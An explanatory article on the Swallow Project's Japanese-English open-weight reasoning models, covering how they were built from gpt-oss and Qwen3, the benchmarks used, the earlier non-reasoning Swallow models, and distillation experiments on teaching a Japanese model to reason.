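# GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow: Japanese reasoning models from Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST

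## What was released, and the ideas needed to follow it

GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow are two families of language models, five models in all, that work in Japanese and English. They are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and they are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. Naoaki Okazaki's and Rio Yokota's laboratories at Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), working together as the Swallow Project, released them on 20 February 2026. Their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial and academic use.

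The developers made all five models by further training gpt-oss and Qwen3, which OpenAI and Alibaba had published in 2025. According to the Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), they wanted to add knowledge of Japan and skill in Japanese conversation while keeping, or improving, the originals' abilities in English, mathematics, science and programming. They also had in mind organisations that want to run a model on their own premises and keep their data there. According to the Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), they also built the smallest model to work out how to draw step-by-step reasoning from a model that Alibaba had not yet taught to reason.

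Some English coverage mistakenly credits the work to Tokyo University of Science (東京理科大学), a private university with a similar name in both languages, instead of Institute of Science Tokyo (東京科学大学). Institute of Science Tokyo dates from October 2024, when Tokyo Institute of Technology merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University.

### The five models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Graph" may be a single token, while "asymptote" may take two or three. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

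A dense model uses every parameter in that calculation. A mixture of experts (MoE) uses only some of them, which saves most of the computation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each layer of gpt-oss-20b contains 32 blocks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the top four process it. The model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion, called its active parameters, for each token. The computer must still hold all 20.9 billion in memory.

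The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, and "A3B" means that about three billion of them are active. The last column of the table distinguishes base models, which were trained only to predict text, from models that could already reason.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Design | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | MoE, 4 of 32 experts | gpt-oss-20b (reasoning model) |
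| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | MoE, 4 of 128 experts | gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 8.2 billion | all | dense | Qwen3-8B-Base (base model) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | MoE, 8 of 128 experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (base model) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | about 33 billion | all | dense | Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) |

The figures for the 30B-A3B design come from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and the rounded figure for the 32B comes from the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* (2025), a public table of test results. The two models are almost the same size, but the 30B-A3B does roughly a tenth as much computing per token. Performance need not fall in proportion. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3 models, found that its MoE base models performed about as well as its dense ones while using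 a fifth as many active parameters.

### How such a model learns

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. If the text says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", training adjusts the parameters to make "Tokyo" more probable after "The capital of Japan is". Qwen used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a mostly English training set, which left clear room for a Japanese team to improve the model's Japanese. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so if it is given an exam question, it may well write another question instead of an answer.

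Continual pre-training (CPT) continues the same training on different text. For example, to predict the words of a Japanese web page about a town's summer festival well, the model has to learn the month, the shrine and the name of the dance. The Swallow team relies on CPT for most of the models' new knowledge of Japan.

Post-training is the training that follows pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from instructions paired with good answers. The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-RL-v0.1* (2026), the page that accompanies one of the models, includes a sample request for a casual one-day Tokyo itinerary in Japanese. An SFT example would pair a request like that with a finished itinerary, and the model would learn to produce the itinerary when given the request.

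For a reasoning model, a good answer includes a reasoning trace, the working that comes before the reply. Okazaki's slides on how the team built the models, *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, include a trace that gpt-oss-120b wrote for a math problem in Japanese. The task is to find a + b + c, given that the graph of f(x) = 2x/(x² − 5x − 14) has vertical asymptotes x = a and x = b and a horizontal asymptote y = c.

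The model reasons in English. It starts from the rule that a vertical asymptote occurs where the denominator is zero and the numerator is not, and factors the denominator into (x − 7)(x + 2), which gives 7 and −2. The horizontal asymptote is y = 0, because x² grows faster than 2x. The sum is therefore 7 − 2 + 0 = 5. The trace ends with a note about presentation ("Need to present step-by-step reasoning in Japanese"). The reply is in Japanese, and its last line gives the 5 in a fixed format so that a program can extract it and compare it with the correct answer.

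Software has to detect where the reasoning trace ends. Qwen3 models put the trace between an opening and a closing marker, and gpt-oss models send it to a separate channel. Sometimes a model never finishes its trace, often because it repeats the same thought until it reaches its length limit. Okazaki calls this a reasoning failure, and it leaves no answer to score.

A longer trace generally improves accuracy. OpenAI's models accept three levels of reasoning effort, and on the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The Swallow Project tests both gpt-oss and GPT-OSS Swallow at medium effort, so its comparisons are fair in that respect, but they don't show how Swallow compares with OpenAI's models at their best.

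Nobody writes traces by hand at this scale. The usual alternative is distillation, in which one model, the teacher, generates outputs and another, the student, learns from them. The Swallow team used gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. One problem in the team's training data is to find the smallest number of pens that will fill 49 packages, with none empty and no two holding the same number. In its trace, the teacher adds 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 49 × 50/2 = 1,225, checks whether the question imposes any other condition, and gives 1,225 as the answer. The student trains on the whole trace, including the check.

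Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written solution. Suppose the model attempts the asymptote problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 5, in five of them. A program rewards only those five attempts, and training makes traces like them more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because an automatic check determines the reward. The Swallow team rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, so an attempt that reached 5 through faulty reasoning would have received the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

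All five models went through CPT, SFT and RLVR, in that order.

### Why the starting model matters

Qwen3 Swallow 8B and 30B-A3B started from base models, so the Swallow team had to train them to reason. Qwen had already given extra weight to science, code and reasoning text in the second stage of the base models' pre-training. The other three Swallow models had to start from models that could already reason, because OpenAI published no base version of gpt-oss and Alibaba published none of Qwen3-32B. Alibaba does have an unreleased Qwen3-32B-Base, since Qwen reports test scores for it.

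Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3 Swallow 8B were built from the same base model, so the Swallow Project treats the difference in their scores as a measure of its recipe against Alibaba's. That seems fair for the recipes as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the Japanese text, because the two models also had different teachers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3 models, including the 8B and 30B-A3B, learned to reason by distillation from the flagships Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, while the Swallow models' teacher was gpt-oss-120b. If the Swallow version does better on some test, the cause could be the added text, the teacher or the reinforcement learning.

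For the 32B and the two GPT-OSS models, the comparison is with the starting model. A higher score is a gain from the added training, though much of the reasoning behind it may be inherited. Okazaki warns that simply applying CPT to a reasoning model turns it back into one that does not reason, with a large drop in performance. So for these three models, even matching the starting model's score on a mathematics test is something of an achievement.

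GPT-OSS Swallow 120B started from gpt-oss-120b and also used it as its teacher. Traces from that model can plausibly help it keep a skill through CPT, but it is less clear how they could teach it a new one. GPT-OSS Swallow 20B learned from the same teacher, which is larger and stronger than the model it started from.

### What the tests measure

Nine benchmarks come up repeatedly in the evidence on these models. The Swallow team runs them with its own public software, swallow-evaluation-instruct. The team reports scores from 0 to 1 and differences in points, where one point is 0.01.

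| Benchmark | Language used | What it tests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamC-QA | Japanese | Knowledge specific to Japan, by multiple choice | Share correct |
| GPQA | Japanese, English | Graduate-level science, with questions that are hard to answer by web search | Share correct |
| AIME | English | Contest mathematics from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination | Share correct |
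| MATH-100 | Japanese | Competition mathematics in translation | Share correct |
| LiveCodeBench | English | Programming-contest problems | Share of programs that work |
| JHumanEval | Japanese | Writing short programs from a description | Share of programs that work |
| MMLU-ProX | Japanese | University-level exam questions in many subjects | Share correct |
| WMT20 | Both directions | Translating news articles | BLEU, the overlap with a reference translation |
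| MT-Bench | Japanese, English | Conversation over several turns, from coding to role-play | Marks from another AI model |

JamC-QA comes closest to the project's purpose. Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2026), in *JamC-QA*, describe 2,309 questions that human annotators wrote from scratch on subjects such as customs, geography, law and healthcare. They removed questions that weak models answered easily, which partly explains low scores. In their tests, models with further pre-training on Japanese text did well on administration and law, while models trained from scratch were strong on local and cultural questions. The Swallow models also had further pre-training on Japanese text, so their gains might be uneven across subjects.

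Most of the other Japanese tests are translated from English, including four of the seven (GPQA, MATH-100, JHumanEval and MMLU-ProX) that made up the project's Japanese average at the time of the release. These four measure whether a model can reason about questions written in Japanese, but very little of what it knows about Japan. A model could therefore raise its Japanese average considerably by improving only in mathematics and science.

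GPQA is hard for people too. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field answer 65% of GPQA's 448 questions correctly, while skilled non-experts answer 34% correctly even after half an hour or more with web access.

Some of the tests are small. Two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe MATH-100 in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*. They drew 100 problems at random from a larger English set, had GPT-4o translate them into 55 languages, and dropped one whose translation was inconsistent. With 99 problems left, a difference of about one point is a single problem. The Swallow Project retired MATH-100 in May 2026 because the scores had bunched near the top.

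Most MT-Bench tasks have no answer key, so at the time of the release the project used GPT-4o to grade the replies, giving it reference answers to consult. MT-Bench scores therefore depend on GPT-4o's judgement, unlike AIME scores.

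## December 2023 to mid-2025: the Swallow models that did not reason

Before 2026, every Swallow model answered without first writing a reasoning trace. The team made each one by continual pre-training (CPT) of an open-weight model from abroad. According to Institute of Science Tokyo (2024), they did this because training from scratch takes enormous computing resources, and strengthening one language in an open model such as Meta's Llama is much more efficient.

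Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and the Swallow team trained it further on about 100 billion. For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the Swallow team needed about a twentieth of the compute Meta used.

*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) compared the first Swallow models with Japanese models that other groups had trained from scratch. Swallow 13B averaged 46.3 out of 100 on eight Japanese tests, while LLM-jp-13B and PLaMo-13B averaged 28.9 and 29.2. Most of that lead came from Swallow's starting model, Llama 2 13B, which already averaged 39.6 even though only about 0.1% of its training text was Japanese.

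| Release | Starting models | Japanese tokens added? | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes | First Japanese web corpus |
| March 2024 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral only | First MoE model; program code in the training text |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 8B, 70B | No | Synthetic textbooks, mathematics and translated sentence pairs |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | No | Larger corpus, filtered for educational text |
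| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | No | Web text rewritten as questions and answers |
| May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | No | Llama 3.3 recipe applied to Google's models |
| June 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | No | Refined version of the same recipe |

### Adding Japanese tokens

Llama 2 was also inefficient at reading and writing Japanese. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use, had 32,000 entries but only 700 kanji. It had to spell out any other kanji in bytes, the units in which computers store text, usually using three bytes per kanji.

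Swallow LLM's *Swallow (on Llama 2)* (2023), a page on the project's website, illustrates this with 吾輩は猫である ("I am a cat"), the title and opening sentence of a novel by Natsume Sōseki. Four of its seven characters (は, で, あ and る) are in Llama 2's vocabulary and take one token each. The kanji 吾, 輩 and 猫 are not in the vocabulary and take three each, so the sentence takes 13 tokens, nearly two per character. The extra tokens slow down training and generating text, and less text fits within the model's token limit.

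The team built a Japanese vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. The model's vocabulary grew by 11,176 tokens, to 43,176. The project usually describes this as 16,000 added tokens, which was the target size of the new Japanese vocabulary.

Each new token also needed a vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The team started with the average of the vectors for the tokens that had previously spelled it. For 猫, that would be the average of the vectors for its three byte tokens.

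Yasuoka (2023), in *Swallowは『雪国』の冒頭をどうトークナイズするのか*, tried the new vocabulary on the first sentence of Kawabata's novel *Snow Country*, 国境の長いトンネルを抜けると雪国であった。 Swallow splits its 21 characters, including the full stop, into 13 tokens, among them whole words such as 国境 (border), 長い (long) and トンネル (tunnel). Llama 2 had no Japanese token longer than one character, so it would need at least 21 tokens.

Japanese text across the training corpus shrank to about 56% of its former length, which fits the 78% gain in generation efficiency that Fujii and colleagues report (1/0.562 is 1.78). Some English accounts give the reduction itself as 56.2%, which is inconsistent with that gain.

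The effect on accuracy is less clear. When Fujii and colleagues trained versions with and without the added tokens, question-answering scores differed by up to about 10% in either direction, with no consistent pattern, and summarisation was 5–15% worse with the added tokens at every model size. *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models* (2024) reports that replacing Llama 2 7B's whole vocabulary with 100,000 Japanese-oriented tokens improved its results on Japanese commonsense tests after 100 billion tokens of training. Keeping the trained vectors of the tokens that the two vocabularies shared improved results further, and worked better than the averaging method of Fujii and colleagues. The Swallow team may therefore have missed some accuracy by adding tokens the way it did.

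The team also extended Mistral 7B's vocabulary, but not Mixtral's. According to Swallow LLM's *Llama 3 Swallow* (2024), the team tried adding 48,000 tokens to Llama 3, whose vocabulary already had 2,314 kanji. This made text only 20% shorter, compared with 42% for Llama 2 and 38% for Mistral, and the team gave up the practice and did not resume it for any later model up to June 2025.

Adding tokens also makes models harder to merge, and the team wanted to merge Llama 3 models. It subtracted the parameters of Meta's base model from those of Meta's instruction-tuned model and added the difference to its own Japanese base model. This gave the Japanese model some of Meta's instruction tuning without the team having to repeat it.

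### What the first models gained and forgot

A model that trains on new text may forget what it learned earlier. A common remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, but Meta had not released Llama 2's. The team therefore used other English text for 10% of the mixture, half of it from web pages and half from scientific papers. The other 90% was Japanese, nearly all from the web. The team had also tried equal shares of the two languages, but after 20 billion tokens, the model trained on the 9:1 mixture scored slightly higher on Japanese tests.

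Fujii and colleagues then tested the three sizes of Llama 2 before and after CPT. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from an older set of tests, so they cannot be compared with the 2026 scores.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight Japanese tests | 32.0 → 39.4 | 39.6 → 46.3 | 48.3 → 55.3 |
| Average of six English tests | 49.0 → 44.0 | 54.0 → 49.2 | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| NIILC (encyclopedic questions in Japanese) | 34.1 → 59.7 | 41.7 → 64.0 | 52.6 → 69.6 |
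| TriviaQA (general knowledge in English) | 62.7 → 48.4 | 72.6 → 58.5 | 82.4 → 77.6 |
| MGSM (school arithmetic in Japanese) | 7.6 → 12.4 | 13.2 → 20.4 | 35.6 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in English) | 14.1 → 11.3 | 24.0 → 20.4 | 52.8 → 48.7 |
| Translation, English to Japanese | 17.8 → 25.1 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Translation, Japanese to English | 17.4 → 15.1 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 24.0 → 23.0 |

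The largest changes were in knowledge, and larger models seem to lose less of it. The 7B model gained 25.6 points on NIILC and lost 14.3 on TriviaQA, while the 70B model gained 17.0 and lost 4.8.

The arithmetic gains need more caution. MGSM has 250 problems, so the 7B model's improvement amounts to 12 more correct answers. The 70B model's gain of 12.8 points is more convincing, and the model ended up about equally good at arithmetic in both languages.

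Without paired sentences in the training text, translation improved only into Japanese. Adding about 22 million pairs of Japanese and English sentences improved it in both directions, with relative gains of 9–24% into Japanese and 14–51% into English. The pairs had no consistent effect on other abilities.

Japanese scores rose fastest over the first 20 billion tokens and were still rising at 100 billion. Models other than Llama 2 also benefited. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of 6.6 to 8.1 points on Japanese tests across five starting models, including Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

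### Trying to keep the English

The next models also gained in Japanese and lost in English. In Swallow LLM's *Swallow (Mistral)* (2024), retraining raised Mistral 7B's Japanese average from 37.2 to 45.2 and lowered its English average from 55.8 to 50.4. Mixtral lost only 2.1 points in English. The comparison can't separate any effect of its larger size from that of its training mixture, which was 28% English instead of 10% because of problems in debugging the training software.

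For Llama 3.1, the team also changed the Japanese training text. It trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling academic articles in Japanese Wikipedia, and in a trial on Llama 3 8B it kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) reports that this filter and revised rules for discarding poor pages together raised the NIILC score from 56.1 to 60.7 and the score for translation into Japanese from 26.1 to 29.7. The arithmetic score fell from 34.4 to 28.4, so the team included a synthetic textbook collection with mathematical content in the final mixture.

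The team also chose its English text and program code more carefully. On its newer set of English tests, Swallow 7B had lost 6.1 points, but Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B lost only 0.6, and the 70B model gained about 1.5. But the 70B model's Japanese average was 59.3, the same as Llama 3 Swallow 70B's. The team suspected that its effort to protect English had held back the model's Japanese.

### Which abilities need Japanese text

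If skills in mathematics and programming carry over from English, a Japanese team can use its Japanese text for other things. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024), a study by members of the Swallow team, tested whether they do, using 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models and 19 tests in Japanese and English. It included only base models so that differences in instruction tuning would not affect the results.

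They first checked whether models that did well on an English test also did well on its Japanese counterpart. The correlation was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for programming, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores for translation into Japanese had almost no correlation with scores on the English tests, and NIILC scores mostly correlated negatively with them.

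Next they used principal component analysis to find a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation in the scores. The first factor, a general ability, accounted for 65.2%. The second, at 15.4%, was concentrated in translation into Japanese and two tests of Japanese knowledge, one of them NIILC. The third, at 7.0%, covered arithmetic and programming in both languages.

Finally, they estimated the training compute for each language by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens in that language. Swallow 7B was trained on about 102 billion Japanese tokens and Llama 2 7B on about 2 billion, so Swallow's Japanese compute was about 50 times larger. The Japanese factor correlated with the logarithm of Japanese compute (0.78) but only weakly with English compute (0.16). General ability correlated strongly with English compute (0.92).

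These are correlations among existing models, and many of the token counts are estimates. The pattern held when the researchers removed the models that had undergone CPT on Japanese text, although this left only ten models for the Japanese budget. It also conflicts with earlier work. In the researchers' survey of studies in various languages, eight of nine found that training on the local language improved commonsense reasoning, and five of seven found gains in academic subjects. Fujii and colleagues had also seen Japanese arithmetic improve with such training. Both findings can be true, since a strong English model may start out much better at Japanese arithmetic and still benefit from some Japanese text.

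Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) describes a later experiment that offers more direct evidence. The team trained Llama 3 8B on 50 billion tokens of Japanese text, nearly all from the web. The second row below shows the result. For the third row, the team used educational pages and question-and-answer text that Google's Gemma 2 27B had written from such pages.

| Llama 3 8B | NIILC | Translation into Japanese | Arithmetic | Academic subjects | Programming |
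|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CPT | 40.0 | 22.0 | 33.2 | 45.6 | 33.1 |
| Japanese web text | 56.3 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 23.9 |
| Educational pages and questions | 65.3 | 28.5 | 41.6 | 55.9 | 25.4 |

Training on ordinary web text improved the models' knowledge and translation, had almost no effect on arithmetic or academic subjects, and made them worse at programming. This is close to what Saito and colleagues would predict. Training on the questions and answers helped with a much wider range of tasks, but Gemma generated them, so some of the gain may come from distilling Gemma's abilities.

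Programming remained the weak point when the team applied this recipe to Llama 3.3 70B. Its NIILC score rose from 57.0 to 73.2, but its score for programming from Japanese descriptions fell by 14 points. That drop was over 20 points before the team used a language model to rewrite the code in the training text. Fine-tuning, which included a million programming examples, then recovered about 10 points.

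According to Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025), CPT raised the Gemma 2 9B base model's Japanese average by 5.8 points and lowered its English average by only 0.2. However, the finished Swallow model scored just 1.0 point higher in Japanese than Google's own instruction-tuned 9B model, and 3.8 points lower in English. The team used no English examples in fine-tuning, which probably explains part of the English gap.

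### The arrival of reasoning models

By mid-2025, base models from abroad were catching up with Swallow in Japanese. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) reports a Japanese average of 54.3 for the Swallow model, slightly below the 55.1 of Qwen3-8B-Base. Swallow was better at Japanese question answering and translation, and Qwen was better at mathematics, academic subjects and programming.

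The team could not yet judge the reasoning models fairly. In March 2025 it tested Llama and Qwen models that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Some scores dropped by as much as 30 points, because the tests placed solved examples before each question and DeepSeek-R1 works best with the question alone. The team withheld these results and left out OpenAI's o1, which was too expensive to test. In June it excluded the finished Qwen3 models and said it was building a new set of tests.

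The training data was a harder problem. For the Llama 3.3 model, the team had taken real users' messages to chatbots, translated them into Japanese and had Gemma 2 27B write six answers to each. Gemma also graded the answers, and the team kept the best. This worked well for conversation, and Llama 3.3 Swallow scored 77.2 on the Japanese MT-Bench, about the same as Gemma 2 27B's 76.8. But Gemma 2 answers directly, as do the other models that wrote answers for the project in these years (Mixtral, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3). The instruction data therefore contained no reasoning traces, and neither did the text for CPT. The recipe could not teach a base model to write reasoning traces, and a model that already wrote them would have trained on billions of tokens that contained none.

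## Experiments before the release: how a Japanese model learns to reason

Okazaki warns that ordinary CPT undoes a model's reasoning, so the team could not simply train a model that already reasoned on its usual Japanese text. The alternative was to add the Japanese first and teach the reasoning afterwards. Mizuki, Fujii and colleagues (2026), members of the Swallow team, tested ways of doing this in *蒸留による日英推論型大規模言語モデル構築戦略の探索*, a paper on building Japanese-English reasoning models by distillation. They applied SFT to one Japanese model in ten different ways, varying the language, the subject, the teacher, the length of the reasoning traces and whether traces were included, and ran 16 benchmarks on each resulting model. The paper appeared in March 2026, a few weeks after the finished models.

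### The student and its training examples

The student was Qwen3-8B-Base after CPT on about 52 billion tokens. Roughly half of these came from Japanese web pages or text a model had written from them, and mathematics and code made up about 10% each. CPT raised scores by 7 points on JamC-QA, 6 on translation into Japanese and 7 on English GPQA. The researchers checked that the student, like Qwen's base model, still answered without a reasoning trace.

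Just under 15% of the CPT text consisted of questions and answers from which the researchers had removed the reasoning traces. They reused some of this material in SFT with the traces included. For those examples, the student model had already been trained on the answers and mainly had the reasoning left to learn.

Qwen's pre-training had also included reasoning text, so SFT may have drawn out an ability the model already partly had. A base model without such pre-training might need more examples.

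The researchers took the technical questions for SFT from Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1, a public NVIDIA collection, with programming, mathematics and science in the ratio 2:2:1. For conversation, they used LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between people and chatbots. They made Japanese versions of the English prompts from both sources by machine translation, so the Japanese examples contain few questions that only a Japanese user would ask.

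NVIDIA's collection already included traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1 for the English technical questions. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a second set for those questions, and all the traces and replies for the Japanese questions and the conversations. Every trace is in English, because gpt-oss, according to the paper, cannot reason in Japanese. A Japanese example thus has a Japanese question, English working and a Japanese reply. (*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) later trained Qwen3 Swallow 8B to write its traces in Japanese.)

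The teachers' outputs differed greatly in length. For an English technical question, gpt-oss-120b averaged 2,300 tokens of trace and reply at medium effort and 7,700 at high effort, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,300. The problem about filling 49 packages with pens shows where the extra length comes from. At medium effort, gpt-oss checks its answer of 1,225 once. At high effort, it keeps returning to 1,225 after testing other readings of the problem, such as that the packages are identical or unlabelled. DeepSeek-R1 writes that it is probably overthinking, then continues looking for a smaller sum.

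### The ten conditions

The researchers trained the student for one pass over each set of examples. They tested it with sampled decoding, in which the model picks each token partly at random from the more probable ones. They also recorded how often reasoning failures occurred, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

The table shows five of the 16 scores, with the failure rate in brackets. "Technical" means mathematics, science and programming. gpt-oss ran at medium reasoning effort unless noted.

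| Condition | SFT examples | GPQA, Japanese | MATH-100, Japanese | MT-Bench, Japanese | AIME, English | LiveCodeBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | None | 0.375 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 500,000 technical, English, gpt-oss | 0.426 (3%) | 0.859 (2%) | 0.795 (41%) | 0.379 (10%) | 0.296 (6%) |
| 2 | 500,000 technical, Japanese, gpt-oss | 0.458 (4%) | 0.862 (1%) | 0.825 (10%) | 0.378 (9%) | 0.260 (5%) |
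| 3 | 1,500,000 technical, English, R1 | 0.266 (82%) | 0.579 (51%) | 0.636 (32%) | 0.632 (29%) | 0.458 (26%) |
| 4 | 500,000 technical, English, R1 | 0.317 (67%) | 0.645 (38%) | 0.685 (50%) | 0.505 (34%) | 0.362 (38%) |
| 5 | Condition 4 plus 100,000 Japanese conversations | 0.391 (16%) | 0.812 (4%) | 0.840 (4%) | 0.516 (35%) | 0.366 (39%) |
| 6 | Condition 4 plus 100,000 English conversations | 0.402 (19%) | 0.818 (4%) | 0.812 (12%) | 0.508 (36%) | 0.347 (33%) |
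| 7 | Condition 5 with no traces in the conversations | 0.373 (0%) | 0.686 (0%) | 0.760 (10%) | 0.525 (36%) | 0.377 (37%) |
| 8 | 100,000 conversations only, half in each language | 0.388 (9%) | 0.816 (2%) | 0.804 (7%) | 0.152 (22%) | 0.220 (8%) |
| 9 | 500,000 technical, English, gpt-oss at high effort | 0.453 (42%) | 0.872 (9%) | 0.641 (58%) | 0.434 (55%) | 0.204 (74%) |
| 10 | 250,000 technical, English, R1; 250,000 technical, Japanese, gpt-oss; conversations as in 8 | 0.449 (3%) | 0.859 (3%) | 0.818 (4%) | 0.471 (35%) | 0.252 (11%) |

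A failed run can still score, because if the trace never closes, the test software looks for an interim answer inside it and marks that. In condition 9, the model scored 0.515 on the English GPQA although only 49% of its runs finished, so some of its correct answers must have come from unfinished traces. A user would have received no reply in those cases, so the failure rate is as important as the score.

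### English examples, Japanese questions

Condition 1 contains no Japanese, yet it improved the student's results on Japanese technical questions. MATH-100 rose by 10.1 points, MMLU-ProX by 9.6, JHumanEval by 9.4 and GPQA by 5.1. The paper describes all four as gains of 10 points, although GPQA rose by only about half that. The English technical scores rose by 7 to 28 points.

Using Japanese questions instead in condition 2 changed little. MATH-100 and AIME scores were almost identical. The Japanese GPQA score was 3.2 points higher, a difference of 14 questions out of 448. The model attempted each question once, and the paper reports only one training run per condition, so the gap could be chance. Mizuki and colleagues conclude that technical reasoning carries over from English to Japanese, and that there is little to gain from teaching it in Japanese.

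The comparison supports this, although not all of the gain over the student comes from technical reasoning. Condition 8 had conversations and no separate technical set, but still produced more than half of condition 1's improvement on MATH-100, MMLU-ProX and JHumanEval. It also raised LiveCodeBench from 0.013 to 0.220. The student's score of 0.013 suggests that it often failed to present a usable program, and practice at answering requests may have fixed much of that. The AIME scores are the clearest evidence that the technical examples mattered, because condition 8 left AIME at 0.152 and condition 1 raised it to 0.379.

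On most benchmarks, the researchers also tested the student with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but tested the fine-tuned models with sampling. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between two fine-tuned models.

The language of the examples did matter for conversation. On the Japanese MT-Bench, 41% of runs failed after training on English technical questions, compared with 10% after training on the Japanese versions. A model trained only under condition 1 would solve Japanese mathematics problems reliably but often fail to reply to a Japanese request for an email draft.

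More English data made the problem worse, though the English scores alone would not have shown it. With three times as many DeepSeek-R1 examples (condition 3 against condition 4), the AIME score rose by 12.7 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 9.6. On the Japanese GPQA, however, the failure rate rose from 67% to 82% and the score fell to 0.266, barely better than guessing among four options. MATH-100 fell by 6.6 points. JHumanEval was an exception, gaining 4.4 points with slightly fewer failures.

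### Conversations with and without traces

Adding 100,000 Japanese conversations to the DeepSeek-R1 examples (condition 5 against condition 4) repaired most of the damage. The MT-Bench score rose by 15.5 points, and the score on M-IFEval-Ja, a Japanese test of following instructions, rose by 20.3. The failure rate on MATH-100, a mathematics test, also fell from 38% to 4%.

The researchers take this to mean that training on conversations in a language makes reasoning in that language more stable, but their figures do not fully fit that interpretation. English conversations (condition 6) also brought the failure rate on the Japanese MATH-100 down to 4%, and cut the rate on the Japanese GPQA almost as much as the Japanese conversations did. On the English GPQA, they raised the failure rate from 10% to 29%. The traces in the conversations, at about 800 tokens in English and 1,400 in Japanese,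 were much shorter than those in the technical examples. The student may have needed some short, completed traces in its training data, in either language, though that would not explain the higher failure rate on the English GPQA.

Condition 7 used the same Japanese requests, but the examples had no traces. The resulting model still reasoned in English, where its AIME and LiveCodeBench scores were slightly higher than condition 5's. It no longer reasoned when given a technical question in Japanese, so it had no reasoning failures there. Its MATH-100 score fell from 0.812 to 0.686, below the student's score before any SFT, and its Japanese GPQA score returned to the student's level.

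The conversations that caused this made up one in six examples but, because they were short, only about 2.5% of the tokens. The student seems to have learned to answer Japanese prompts directly, and to have applied this to mathematics and science that the conversations had not covered. It still sometimes reasoned in Japanese, since 10% of runs on MT-Bench ended with the reasoning trace still open.

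This finding mattered to the Swallow team because none of the Japanese instruction data from its earlier models included reasoning traces. Mizuki and colleagues advise anyone with such data to add traces before using it for a reasoning model.

Okazaki's slides illustrate the same point by comparing condition 7 with condition 1, which scored 0.686 and 0.859 on MATH-100. But those two conditions also had different teachers for the technical questions. Condition 7 did better on the Japanese questions than condition 4, which had the same teacher and no conversations (0.686 against 0.645 on MATH-100). A model that answers directly can outscore one that reasons but often fails to finish. The fair comparison is with condition 5, which differs from condition 7 only in the traces, and condition 7 scored 12.6 points lower.

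Traces also helped in ordinary conversation. Removing them lowered the scores on MT-Bench by 8 points and on M-IFEval-Ja by 12, even though neither test is mainly about mathematics or science.

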